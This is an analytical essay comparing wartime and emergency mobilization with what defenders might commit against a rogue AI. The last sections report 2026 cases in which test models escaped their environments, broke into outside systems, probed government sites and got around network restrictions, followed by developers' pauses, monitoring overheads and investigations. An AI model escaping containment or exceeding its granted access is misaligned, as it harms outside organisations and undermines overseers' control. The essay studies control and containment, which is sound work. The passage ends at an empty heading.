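Germany's attack on France in May 1940 prompted the United States to mobilize partially. Roosevelt revived an advisory commission from the First World War and recruited industrialists to it. On June 13 the Army's chief of staff estimated that the Army would need production of up to 36,000 aircraft a year by April 1942, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. A new tax rule let companies write off the cost of munitions plants over five years. British and French orders were already helping aircraft makers expand.

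But the commission had no formal leader and no authority. Its successor, the Office of Production Management, opened in January 1941 without control over civilian production. Many companies preferred their civilian customers, and Gropman notes that the boom and bust of the First World War had hurt them. Many businesses still feared flooded postwar markets even after the United States entered the war, according to Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*.

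The car industry shows how long a decision could take. Leon Henderson, who ran the agency for prices and civilian supply, ordered cuts in future car production in July 1941. The Office of Production Management, staffed largely by industrialists, disputed his authority, and in August Roosevelt sided with the office. A new priorities board then ordered cuts that took effect at the end of November. The last car left the production line on February 10, 1942, about seven months after Henderson's order but only nine weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Car makers went on to produce about a fifth of all American munitions.

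The build-up before Pearl Harbor still mattered. *Defensive War*, part of an official history of the American war effort, reports that about 15% of industrial production was already for military purposes when the United States entered the war. Planners had also surveyed some 30,000 firms by 1940, and more than 90% of the negotiated weapons contracts went to these firms.

The planners knew much less about materials. They estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war, but the real requirement was nearly a million tons.

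### Money, contracts and impossible targets

After Pearl Harbor, money stopped being a constraint. Congress appropriated almost $100 billion within six months and another $60 billion in the four months after that. *The Requirement* quotes General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, as saying in January 1942 that the Army now had "all the money and no time".

On January 16, Roosevelt created the War Production Board under Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears. Nelson had the power to direct industry and allocate materials, but he let the armed services place their own contracts. In the first half of 1942, the services placed contracts worth over $100 billion, more than the whole economy had produced in its best previous year.

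The board's Planning Committee had already warned that the targets were too high. In February it estimated that $40 billion of munitions and war construction was feasible for 1942, while schedules had reached $47 billion, according to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946). *Full Tide of War*, from the same official history as *Defensive War*, puts the services' combined programmes for the year at about $60 billion.

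Production targets that are too high can reduce output. Suppose a country has two thirds of the parts it needs for its planned tanks. If it spreads the parts evenly across all the tanks, none can fight. If it cuts the plan by a third, it can finish all the remaining tanks. In 1942, each procurement officer pressed for early delivery and each contractor ordered whatever it could, which spread the shortage by accident. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines.

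A priority system should have prevented this, but officials gave so many contracts top priority that the rating did not guarantee supplies. Manufacturers also overstated their needs to get more material, according to HistoryNet. During the summer, scores of production lines shut down for lack of materials or components.

The dispute peaked in October, when the Planning Committee reported that the $115 billion programme for 1943 was impossible. Two of its economists, Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, had compared the programme with estimates of national output and the labour force. Their analysis implied that the invasion of Europe planned for 1943 would have to wait until at least 1944. General Brehon Somervell, the Army's supply chief, called their data unreliable. He wanted the report "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men", according to *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*,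 the Hoover Institution's review of a book about the dispute.

Nathan and Kuznets largely won the argument. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein 2001) concludes that they had an immediate effect on war spending in 1942 and 1943. The Army's supply programme for 1942 fell in several steps from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, roughly what industry delivered.

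Ambitious targets have some merit, since American industry beat the committee's $40 billion estimate for 1942 by about 10%. The War Production Board accepted that high goals encourage effort, but it objected to impossible ones because they threw production out of balance and could make more important programmes miss their targets.

### Organization or time to build

Monthly American munitions production peaked in November 1943. The table compares yearly munitions output, valued at 1943 costs, with the military burden and two production indexes.

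| Year | Military burden | Munitions output | Explosives and ammunition (1939 = 100) | Steel (1939 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2% | $2.8 billion | 140 | 131 |
| 1941 | 11% | $8.5 billion | 424 | 171 |
| 1942 | 31% | $31.6 billion | 2,167 | 190 |
| 1943 | 42% | $56.4 billion | 3,803 | 202 |
| 1944 | 42% | $61.3 billion | 2,033 | 197 |

The total for 1944 is higher than for 1943 because production was still climbing in early 1943 but stayed fairly close to its peak for much of 1944. Steel production only doubled while ammunition production rose 38-fold, so most of the change came from redirecting materials rather than producing more of them.

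Many historians credit the final surge to the Controlled Materials Plan, under which the War Production Board rationed steel, copper and aluminium. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) dispute this in *The Paradox of Planning*. They looked for sudden changes in the growth of monthly output and found that growth accelerated in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944, with no general acceleration when the plan took effect. By July 1943, when the plan became compulsory, munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime maximum.

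They suggest that much of the delay was the time needed to build factories and train workers, and that high profits drew companies in without the government directing them in detail. Some details support this. Shipyard productivity fell at first as new workers learned their jobs. Kuznets estimated that in early 1943 war industries were still only about 75% as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939. He had also warned that some types of machine tools required for 1942 could take more than two years to supply.

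Military vehicles were an exception. Their output did not accelerate suddenly in January 1942, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute partly to the Army's ability to take trucks directly from civilian production lines. A defender can mobilize such products almost as soon as it decides to.

Gropman blames organization more. No office had enough presidential support to settle disputes between the military and civilian agencies until May 1943, and Gropman thinks better management could have raised output. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's test cannot rule this out, because it shows when output changed, not what a better-run programme would have achieved. But it does suggest that the 1943 reorganization came too late to save much time. The months lost to politics and reluctance before Pearl Harbor would have been easier to save, because factory construction could have started earlier.

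### When to start the clock

The American delay looks very different depending on the event from which it is measured.

| Starting point | Date | Months until peak munitions output |
|---|---|---|
| First federal mobilization agency | August 1939 | 51 |
| Germany's attack on France | May 1940 | 42 |
| Declaration of war | December 1941 | 23 |

Measuring from the declaration of war understates how long a large industrial country takes to mobilize. It gives a figure of under two years, but leaves out most of the time spent on recognition and decision and much of the time spent on conversion. The United States had spent the 19 months before it declared war expanding its aircraft industry, setting up agencies and placing orders. At the end of 1941 it also had about five million unemployed people, whom it could put to work without drawing workers from other jobs. A country with full employment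 and no preparation would probably need longer than 23 months.

The opposite error is to measure the delay from the earliest sign that looks ominous in hindsight. Dating the American delay from the mid-1930s would add several years, but governments also receive warnings of wars that never happen, and they cannot mobilize for all of them. August 1939 and May 1940 are both defensible starting points. The delay was roughly four and a quarter years from the first date and three and a half from the second.

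Early warning does not guarantee readiness either. When the United States entered the First World War, the war had lasted 32 months and American companies had already filled large orders for Britain and France. American ground and air forces still fought largely with French and British munitions.

A rogue AI may never prompt anything like a declaration of war, so the defenders' delay would have to be measured from the first evidence that could justify spending on containment to specific commitments of money, staff and computing capacity.

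### Countries that started earlier

Germany and the Soviet Union began to mobilize in peacetime. Harrison explains that the Axis powers knew the risk of relying on quick victories, while the Soviet government wanted insurance against an attack. The western Allies waited until they thought war was inevitable. Germany spent 23% of national income on its military in 1939, compared with 15% in Britain and 1% in the United States.

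Britain then moved quickly, reaching 44% in 1940 and 53% in 1941. It passed 40% about three years before the United States did. The war reached Britain sooner, so this gap is weak evidence about which government was better at mobilizing. Britain's rise shows that a rich country with some preparation can complete most of its mobilization in a year.

A drawback of starting early is that weapons can become obsolete. They improved so fast during the war that models from its first years needed replacing. The United States partly avoided this by spending first on new factories, whereas Germany concentrated on getting more weapons out of existing plants, which produced arms sooner but fewer of them later. A defender who expects an attack within months should prefer the German approach, provided that it still invests somewhat in new capacity.

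### How fast the share can rise

Harrison calculated the largest increase in each country's military burden over any two years of the war. The starting and ending burdens below come from the same data.

| Country | Years | Burden at start and end | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1940–42 | 17% to 61% | 44 |
| Japan | 1942–44 | 33% to 76% | 43 |
| Britain | 1939–41 | 15% to 53% | 38 |
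| United States | 1941–43 | 11% to 42–43% | 31–32 |
| Germany | 1939–41 | 23% to 52% | 29 |
| Italy | 1939–41 | 8% to 23% | 15 |

A defender that starts at 2% would reach 46% after two years at the Soviet rate, 33–34% at the American rate, and 17% at the Italian rate. The largest increases from one calendar year to the next were 33 points, in the Soviet Union in 1942 and Japan in 1944.

These figures are best used as an upper bound on how fast a country can mobilize once it has decided to. They come from the two years of a total war when mobilization rose fastest, and every country in the table had already begun to mobilize. Part of the Soviet increase came from the fall in Soviet output. Japan's increase came too late to prevent defeat.

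The bound applies to money, people and industry. It may not apply to computer chips already in use, which might be switched to new tasks faster than factories can. The bound also measures spending, which can grow faster than usable defence, as it did in 1942, when some American factories sat idle.

Governments that are not fighting for survival mobilize far more slowly. The Council of the EU expects members' defence spending to rise by half a percentage point of GDP between 2024 and 2026, a thirtieth of Italy's increase, despite a major war in a neighbouring country. Recent European experience is a better guide than the Second World War to how fast governments will mobilize against a threat they regard as serious but not existential.

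### Fighting with what already exists

Until conversion produces something, a defender can use only what it already has or can get from others. In 1936, Army logisticians reported that the forces raised in the first 30 days after M-Day could have food, shelter and transport, but would not have enough aircraft, tanks, anti-aircraft guns, radios and gas masks.

The first months of the Pacific war followed this pattern. American forces fought a delaying action in the Philippines, where Bataan fell in April 1942 and Corregidor in May. The Navy was better prepared because it had been building ships since the mid-1930s. It checked the Japanese advance in the Coral Sea in May and inflicted heavy losses near Midway in June, well before American shipbuilding reached its peak.

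Germany and Japan hoped to win before their richer enemies could mobilize. Harrison argues that they failed because the Allies were unexpectedly willing to resist and managed to delay defeat long enough to use their resources. Geography also helped, since oceans protected American factories from bombing and China was too large for Japan to conquer completely. Britain fought on after France surrendered in June 1940, and the Soviet Union survived the German invasion a year later despite enormous losses. By 1942–43 the western Allies had had time to build a three-to-one advantage over the forces opposing them.

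France was defeated before it had time to mobilize. Germany then extracted 30–40% of France's wartime national product, and similar shares from the Netherlands and Norway. A defender that falls before it mobilizes can therefore add to the attacker's resources and reduce the defenders'. The Allied great powers had 2.4 times the output of the Axis great powers before the war, but only twice as much in 1941. The ratio rose to 3.3 in 1944, helped by American growth and Soviet recovery.

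A delay harms the defenders more when the attacker is growing faster. Suppose an attacker starts with 1% of all resources and uses everything it has, while the defenders hold the rest. The defenders either mobilize 2%, 11%, 31% and 42% of their resources in successive years, as the United States did, or begin that increase a year late. The table shows the ratio of the defenders' mobilized resources to the attacker's in each year, so a value below 1 means the attacker fields more.

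| Attacker's growth | Defenders' response | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | Starts at once | 2.0 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Doubles every year | Starts a year late | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Triples every year | Starts at once | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Triples every year | Starts a year late | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The calculation ignores stocks built up in earlier years and assumes no one wins outright before year 3. Even so, losing one year turns the defenders' narrow lead over the faster-growing attacker into a deficit. Their lead grows only while their mobilized share grows at a faster rate than the ratio of the attacker's resources to their own. A mobilized share of 42% can barely double again, while an attacker with 8% of resources can keep growing.

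Slowing the attacker can therefore help defenders as much as mobilizing faster. If defenders used existing staff and tools to limit a rogue AI to doubling each year instead of tripling, their lead in year 3 would be 4.8 rather than 1.1, even if they mobilized the same share of their resources.

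## Emergencies that were not wars

Governments and companies have faced threats that resemble a rogue AI in some ways, and they spent far less on them than states have spent on total war. The states that put 40% or more of national income into the Second World War knew who their enemies were and could see their armies. A rogue AI might spread across rented servers for months before anyone noticed. When damage appeared, experts could disagree over whether an AI, a criminal gang or a foreign state had caused it, and there would be no front line to defend.

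### Choosing a comparison

Four features of a threat help to predict how much people will spend on it:

- **Visibility:** can the people who control money and staff see the harm, or must they trust a specialist's warning?
- **Attribution:** do they agree on what is causing it?
- **Speed:** how long do they have between the warning and the damage?
- **Who bears the loss:** does it fall on those who would pay for the defence, or on others?

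| Emergency | Visibility | Attribution | Speed | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total war | Armies and bombing | A named state | Months or years | Nearly everyone |
| Covid-19 | Deaths in every region | A virus that scientists soon identified | Weeks | Nearly everyone, but the old most of all |
| 11 September 2001 | One attack that everyone saw, then hidden plots | A named group | Hours, then an indefinite wait | The victims, though many others felt at risk |
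| Year-2000 computer problem | Hidden until someone tested the software | A known fault with no enemy behind it | A date known decades ahead | Mostly the software's owner |

How visible a threat is and how clearly it can be traced to a source mainly affect when a response starts and how much political support it has. The threat's speed limits what defenders can use, since a threat that does its damage in weeks leaves no time to build anything. Private spending depends most on who bears the loss, since companies have little reason to pay to prevent other people's losses.

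The size of a response does not always match the strength of the evidence for it. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, notes that decades of research on climate change have failed to move governments to vigorous action, whereas the huge effort to fix the year-2000 problem had almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. Much of the damage from climate change comes later and falls on people other than those who would have to act, while a company with faulty software expected to suffer within a year or two.

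The best comparison for a rogue AI could change as events unfold, so an estimate of how much defenders would mobilize should use a different comparison for each stage. While the AI was hidden on other people's servers, the closest match would be the years between pandemics, when specialists warn of a danger that few others notice. After a single spectacular attack, the situation would be more like 11 September. If the AI disrupted hospitals and payments everywhere for weeks, Covid-19 would be closer. A visible attempt to seize power by force would resemble a war.

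### Covid-19: lost output and deliberate spending

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones uses this as a benchmark for spending on AI risk, but sees little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% reflects deaths that occurred despite precautions, so the danger people were responding to was larger.

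In an earlier paper, Hall, Jones and Klenow assumed a mortality rate of 0.44% and calculated that Americans would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. That is the value of preventing all the deaths, which nobody could have done, so the gap between 28% and 4% does not show that Americans did too little.

The 4% was lost output, and most of it did not turn into defence, since cooks from closed restaurants, for example, did not become available to make vaccines. Deliberate spending on fighting the virus was much smaller. Lalani and colleagues (2023), in the *BMJ*, traced at least $31.9 billion of American public money for developing, producing and buying mRNA vaccines up to March 2022. The American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021 provided $47.8 billion for testing, contact tracing and related work. Together these equal about 0.3% of one year's GDP. Other laws added money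 for testing, but even twice the total would be less than 1%. Congress spent far more on supporting households and companies, but the purpose of that spending was to replace lost income, not to fight the virus.

In the formula for the lead, vaccines and tests count as mobilized resources. Lost output normally reduces the defender's total resources, but the shutdown that causes it can also help the defender if it weakens the attacker. Staying at home gave the virus fewer people to infect, and switching off data centres that a rogue AI was using would similarly weaken the AI. The lost income would be a cost of containment, but it would not fund any investigators.

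Most of the early fall in shopping during the COVID-19 pandemic came from people's own choices rather than government orders. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used mobile phone data on visits to 2.25 million American businesses to compare businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had stay-at-home orders, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa did not. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and the orders explained only 7 of those points.

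Fear and legal restrictions arrived at about the same time, so without the comparison across borders, the orders would have seemed to explain almost the whole fall. Several details point to fear. Visits began to drop before most orders took effect, they fell further where more people had died, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones. When some places lifted their orders, visits recovered by only about 5%. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that data from later in the pandemic also showed a modest effect from the orders, 8.9% compared with 7.7% in the spring.

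Other researchers attributed more of the decline to the orders. Gupta and colleagues attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policies, though Goolsbee and Syverson object that jobs may have started to disappear before those policies began. Another study, based on a consumer survey, found that lockdowns greatly reduced spending. Goolsbee and Syverson concede, according to Chicago Booth, that their method can't measure the effect on industries such as manufacturing, where customer visits are a poor measure of output. Their 7 points out of 60 are therefore not a sound basis for dividing up the 4% of GDP.

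Still, much of the response was voluntary, which is encouraging for defenders who have no government to coordinate them. But it depended on people knowing the virus was nearby and being able to protect themselves by avoiding crowds. If an AI were hidden, people would have no local death count to react to, and few could tell which online services to avoid.

### 11 September 2001: the main case of overspending

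Before the September 11 attacks, the United States spent about $25 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism, in 2010 dollars. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart 2014) estimates that annual spending rose by $75 billion over the following decade. Federal agencies accounted for $50 billion of the increase, intelligence for $15 billion, and state and local governments for $10 billion.

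The increase was about 0.5% of GDP. Adding $10 billion in private-sector costs and nearly $50 billion in other costs, such as time spent in airport queues, brings it to just under 1%. These figures leave out the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which cost 1.2% of GDP in their most expensive year.

Mueller and Stewart asked how many attacks there would have to be each year, without any counterterrorism measures, for the extra spending to break even:

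attacks per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

They assumed that the new spending removed half of the total risk. Earlier measures and a more alert public removed another 45%.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed to justify $75 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
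| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

The threat appeared much smaller. In the 12 years after the attacks, 54 cases of Islamist terrorism or planned terrorism came to light in the United States, and the terrorists killed 19 people. Security measures may have deterred other plots, but Mueller and Stewart point out that there were few plots even in the first months, before most of those measures were in place. They are less critical of the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget. If that spending removed 90% of the risk, it would pay for itself by stopping one attack on the scale of 11 September every 60 years.

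Their argument is convincing for bombings and shootings, but for nuclear terrorism it depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. Mueller and Stewart think a nuclear attack by terrorists is very unlikely. Someone who thought that, without counterterrorism, New York had a 3% chance each year of a $5 trillion attack would consider the $75 billion well spent. Most of the concern about rogue AI is also about rare and extreme losses, so Mueller and Stewart's conclusion about overspending doesn't automatically apply to AI.

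The weak connection between spending and estimates of risk does carry over. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council could not find any adequate method of risk analysis behind the Department of Homeland Security's counterterrorism decisions. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart 2011) accuses officials of focusing on worst cases and neglecting how likely they are. Political pressure is only a partial excuse, since voters have often accepted a restrained response, as *Terror, Security, and Money* (Mueller and Stewart 2011) observes.

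A visible attack by a known enemy can thus lead a rich country to spend more than the risk seems to justify. Even so, government spending rose by only about half a per cent of GDP.

### The year-2000 problem: a threat with a deadline

The year-2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in software that stored only the last two digits of each year and so could treat 2000 as 1900. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell 1999), a Commerce Department report, put American repair costs at about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, or $365 per person. Spending peaked in 1998 at about $32 billion (Nextgov 1999), roughly 0.35% of GDP.

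Other estimates were higher. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists one of $134 billion for the United States and another, by the consulting firm Gartner, of $150–225 billion. If Gartner was right and the timing of the spending was the same, spending peaked at between 0.5% and 0.8% of GDP. Estimates for the whole world ranged from $200 billion to $500 billion. There was no agreed method for estimating the cost, and many organisations assumed one dollar per line of code.

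Owners paid for repairs before any damage occurred because the deadline was fixed, and a repair finished in February 2000 might be too late. Brown and Campbell also stress that companies would bear the losses from their own faulty systems. American officials tried to preserve this incentive by insisting that each owner was responsible for repairs. Companies could also test their software and know when they had fixed it, whereas defenders facing a human enemy can rarely confirm that they have fixed their weaknesses.

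Programmers had talked about the fault since the 1980s, but about 60% of American spending came in 1998 and 1999. President Bill Clinton created a council to coordinate the work in February 1998, less than two years before the deadline. Quiggin (2004) writes in *The Y2K scare* that by the time politicians took an interest, it was too late for a cheap solution.

Quiggin argues that most of the money was wasted and that many organisations should have fixed systems only after they failed. Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, yet no failures of critical systems were reported that year. Countries that had done little also had few problems in January 2000. The Senate committee, by contrast, judged that the risks known in 1998 and early 1999 justified the effort. It acknowledged that analysts first expected 2–3% of embedded chips (those built into other equipment) to fail,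 but later cut the estimate to 0.001%.

Comparisons with countries that spent less on Y2K are weaker evidence of overspending than they seem. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reports that the £1.6 million critics often cited as the Italian government's total spending covered only the running costs of its coordinating body. Countries that started late could also use American tools and experience, and multinational companies repaired their own foreign sites. Fixing critical systems was probably worthwhile, but much of the remaining work could probably have waited.

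Quiggin argues that managers overspent because they expected blame, and possibly lawsuits, if they ignored a well-known problem and something failed, but no blame for spending too much. The incentives could be reversed for a disputed threat, because a manager who ignored a warning that many experts rejected could easily defend that decision.

### What remained afterwards

Y2K spending ended fastest. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and an international coordination centre planned to close the next day. Quiggin reports that programmes meant to last for years shut within months. Companies kept the newer computers, the first accurate lists of their systems, and contacts in other industries. Some of the spending only brought forward purchases they would have made anyway.

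Counterterrorism spending lasted much longer than Y2K spending. In 2010 it was still about four times its level before the September 11 attacks, and by 2013 the FBI was spending more on counterterrorism than on its criminal division. Unlike Y2K, terrorism had no date after which everyone could agree that the danger was over. The new money had also created permanent agencies and jobs.

Pandemic preparedness is a good test of whether a much deadlier emergency leaves lasting protection. Covid-19 had killed over a million Americans, and another pandemic remained possible. Congress nevertheless took back $4.3 billion of Covid-19 money in its March 2024 spending package, according to Axios (2024), although it raised the budget of BARDA, the federal agency that funds vaccines and drugs for emergencies. State and local governments have lost about $11.4 billion in pandemic money since the start of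 2025, according to *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky 2026).

Regular budgets held up better than emergency funds, though they can overstate how much protection remains. Congress kept the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) at about $9.1 billion in fiscal year 2026, almost the same as the year before. But the CDC's workforce had fallen by about 28% since late 2024, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026).

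The White House has proposed cutting the 2027 budget of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which runs the national medical stockpile, by about 10% to $3.3 billion. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* would put more money into making medicines in the United States, but would end the main hospital preparedness programme and a reserve of over 260,000 medical volunteers. According to the request, funding for the federal system of emergency medical teams has been level for the past decade, so the pandemic brought no lasting increase.

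Stockpiles need money even when there is no emergency, because medicines expire. ASPR (2026) says that its stockpile budget has not kept up with the cost of what the stockpile is supposed to hold. In July 2026, federal health agencies estimated that they needed $53.5 billion over three years to prepare for pandemics and other health emergencies, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. Flat funding would provide $20 billion, or about 0.02% of GDP a year, while the full $53.5 billion would be about 0.06%.

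### The range as a share of GDP

| Response in the United States | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Preparing for health emergencies, flat funding for 2027–29 | 0.02% a year |
| Covid-19 vaccines and testing | 0.3–0.7% of one year's GDP |
| Year-2000 repairs, peak year | 0.35–0.8% |
| Rise in counterterrorism spending after 11 September | 0.5% a year, or almost 1% with wider costs |
| Output lost during Covid-19 | 4% |

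These figures suit the formula for the lead better than a whole defence budget does, because each covers a response to one kind of threat. They are probably too high for a threat that stays hidden, since all three emergencies became famous and nobody would have spent anything on a danger they didn't recognise.

Deliberate spending in the three emergencies was between 0.3% and 1% of GDP. In the 99-to-1 contest, defenders who mobilized that much would be 0.3 to 1 times as strong as a fully mobilized attacker. The 4% lost during Covid-19 would give them a 4-to-1 lead only if they could turn all of it into defence.

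## What has been committed so far against misbehaving AI systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's response gives some direct evidence of how much of its resources a developer will divert from building AI to controlling it, although the models were not rogue, because OpenAI could still switch them off.

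OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did over the next few weeks. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models (its most advanced ones) from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared on August 18.

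On August 7, tests suggested that an unreleased model called Astra, which had no part in the breach, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. Many jobs involving Astra therefore also stopped until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI acted much faster than the governments that took years to mobilize for war, because one management controlled the chips and could stop its own work. How much it mobilized is harder to estimate. A two-week pause is 3.8% of a year, so if the paused training normally used 30% of OpenAI's compute, the pause affected about 1.2% of the year's total. That is an upper bound on the pause's contribution to defence, because stopping a training run does not automatically put its chips to work on security, just as closing restaurants during the pandemic did not automatically put their resources to work against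 the virus.

The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cut one class of allocation of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) by 59%. Because the percentage applies only to that class, it doesn't show mobilization on a wartime scale. If the class held a fifth of OpenAI's chips, the cut affected about 12% of them, and some of those may have gone to other research. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety, so at least part of the freed capacity likely went to defence.

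### What a 20% overhead means

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of what its models do during research, which is a more lasting commitment than a pause. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it.

OpenAI puts the compute cost of its new AI safety monitoring at 20%, which does not mean that it devotes 20% of all its compute to safety. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for models at least as capable as one called Sol, as well as all tool-using inference with Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not say what share of its total compute this represents. A spokesperson said that the cost comes from internal research and that customers will not pay for it.

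Suppose OpenAI uses 100 units of compute before adding any monitoring, and the monitoring covers 25 of them. It then needs another 5 units, which brings the total to 105. Monitoring takes 5/105, or about 4.8%. If q is the covered fraction of the original compute, the general formula is

monitoring's share of the total = 0.2q ÷ (1 + 0.2q)

| Compute covered by monitoring | Monitoring's share of total compute |
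|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

The share stays below 17% even if the monitoring covers everything. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads, so the 20% is an average.

A 4.8% share would be large compared with ordinary security budgets, which average about 0.7% of revenue. The comparison is loose because one figure measures compute and the other money. Not all of this compute would be available for containment, because OpenAI needs it to monitor its own models. If OpenAI reassigned the chips to hunting a rogue AI on other companies' servers, it would have to either stop its research or continue it unmonitored.

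Monitoring also benefits the developer itself, because a model that attacks outsiders exposes the developer to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. This may explain why OpenAI paid for monitoring without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

### The cost of looking back

OpenAI is also paying to investigate what its agents had already done to other people's systems, which is closer to containment. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that this review costs more than $500,000 a day. The company is using AI to search 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for cases where its models changed websites or obtained login credentials. By early October it had contacted more than 100 organisations, though being contacted does not mean that an agent had compromised an organisation's systems.

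At $500,000 a day, a full year of the review would cost $182.5 million. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to about 1.9 in 2025. If spending rose in proportion, it reached roughly $22 billion in 2025, and a full year of the review would cost about 0.8% of that. The share of 2026 spending is probably lower, because OpenAI has kept expanding and the review did not run all year.

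The News International reports that OpenAI's heaviest users of AI agents each consume more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The whole review therefore costs about as much as 70 of these users.

The review was slow despite its funding. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to non-public data about bushfires on a New South Wales government website, and the company took months to find and report the intrusion. Kitson says OpenAI attributed the delay to the volume of data. By then, the company had alerted six Australian government bodies in about a month. The Australian government responded by telling its agencies to review their outdated technology, a sensible precaution that commits few resources.

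If a rogue AI had been spreading since June, a search that took until autumn would have left it several months to grow. OpenAI also knew which models to look for and held the records of their activity, advantages that other defenders would lack.

### Later pauses

On September 25, OpenAI stopped training its latest models again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

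This halt was broader than the one in July and August. It covered training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the newest models, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. Five days earlier, an agent in a test had got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI decided to begin a new training run rather than restart the one involved, so it lost some time and the compute already used on that run. ChatGPT and the company's paid services for developers kept running throughout.

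That exemption affects estimates of the mobilized share, because OpenAI has so far stopped research and work on future products but not the services that bring in revenue. The chips that run those services are a reserve that OpenAI might use in a more serious emergency, at a much higher cost.

In August, Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. By September 1, Kahn (2026) had reported that Anthropic had temporarily paused some training. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests between April and July.

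北京商报 also reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security and reliability teams and suspended non-essential training. At a company with 5,000 employees, 150 people would be 3% of the staff. The transfer is a clearer case of mobilization than a pause is, because the engineers moved from one task to another. They still had to learn the new work, so their contribution probably grew more slowly than the teams' headcount.

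Condon reports that the heads of both companies have called for AI development to slow down. But when one developer pauses, the rest of the world gains less time than that developer loses. If a company delays one stage of its next model by six weeks, its researchers can continue with smaller experiments and its competitors don't have to stop, so dangerous capabilities could arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

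A pause also has some features of a public good. The developer that stops bears the whole burden and shares the benefit with everyone, including competitors who keep going. The Next Web quotes Axios saying that OpenAI had "blinked first". Both developers were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but expected its strength to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

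The two companies have signed a joint letter asking governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. The American government has shown little interest in slowing it. In September, President Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but Trump said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

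### An earlier promise of 20%

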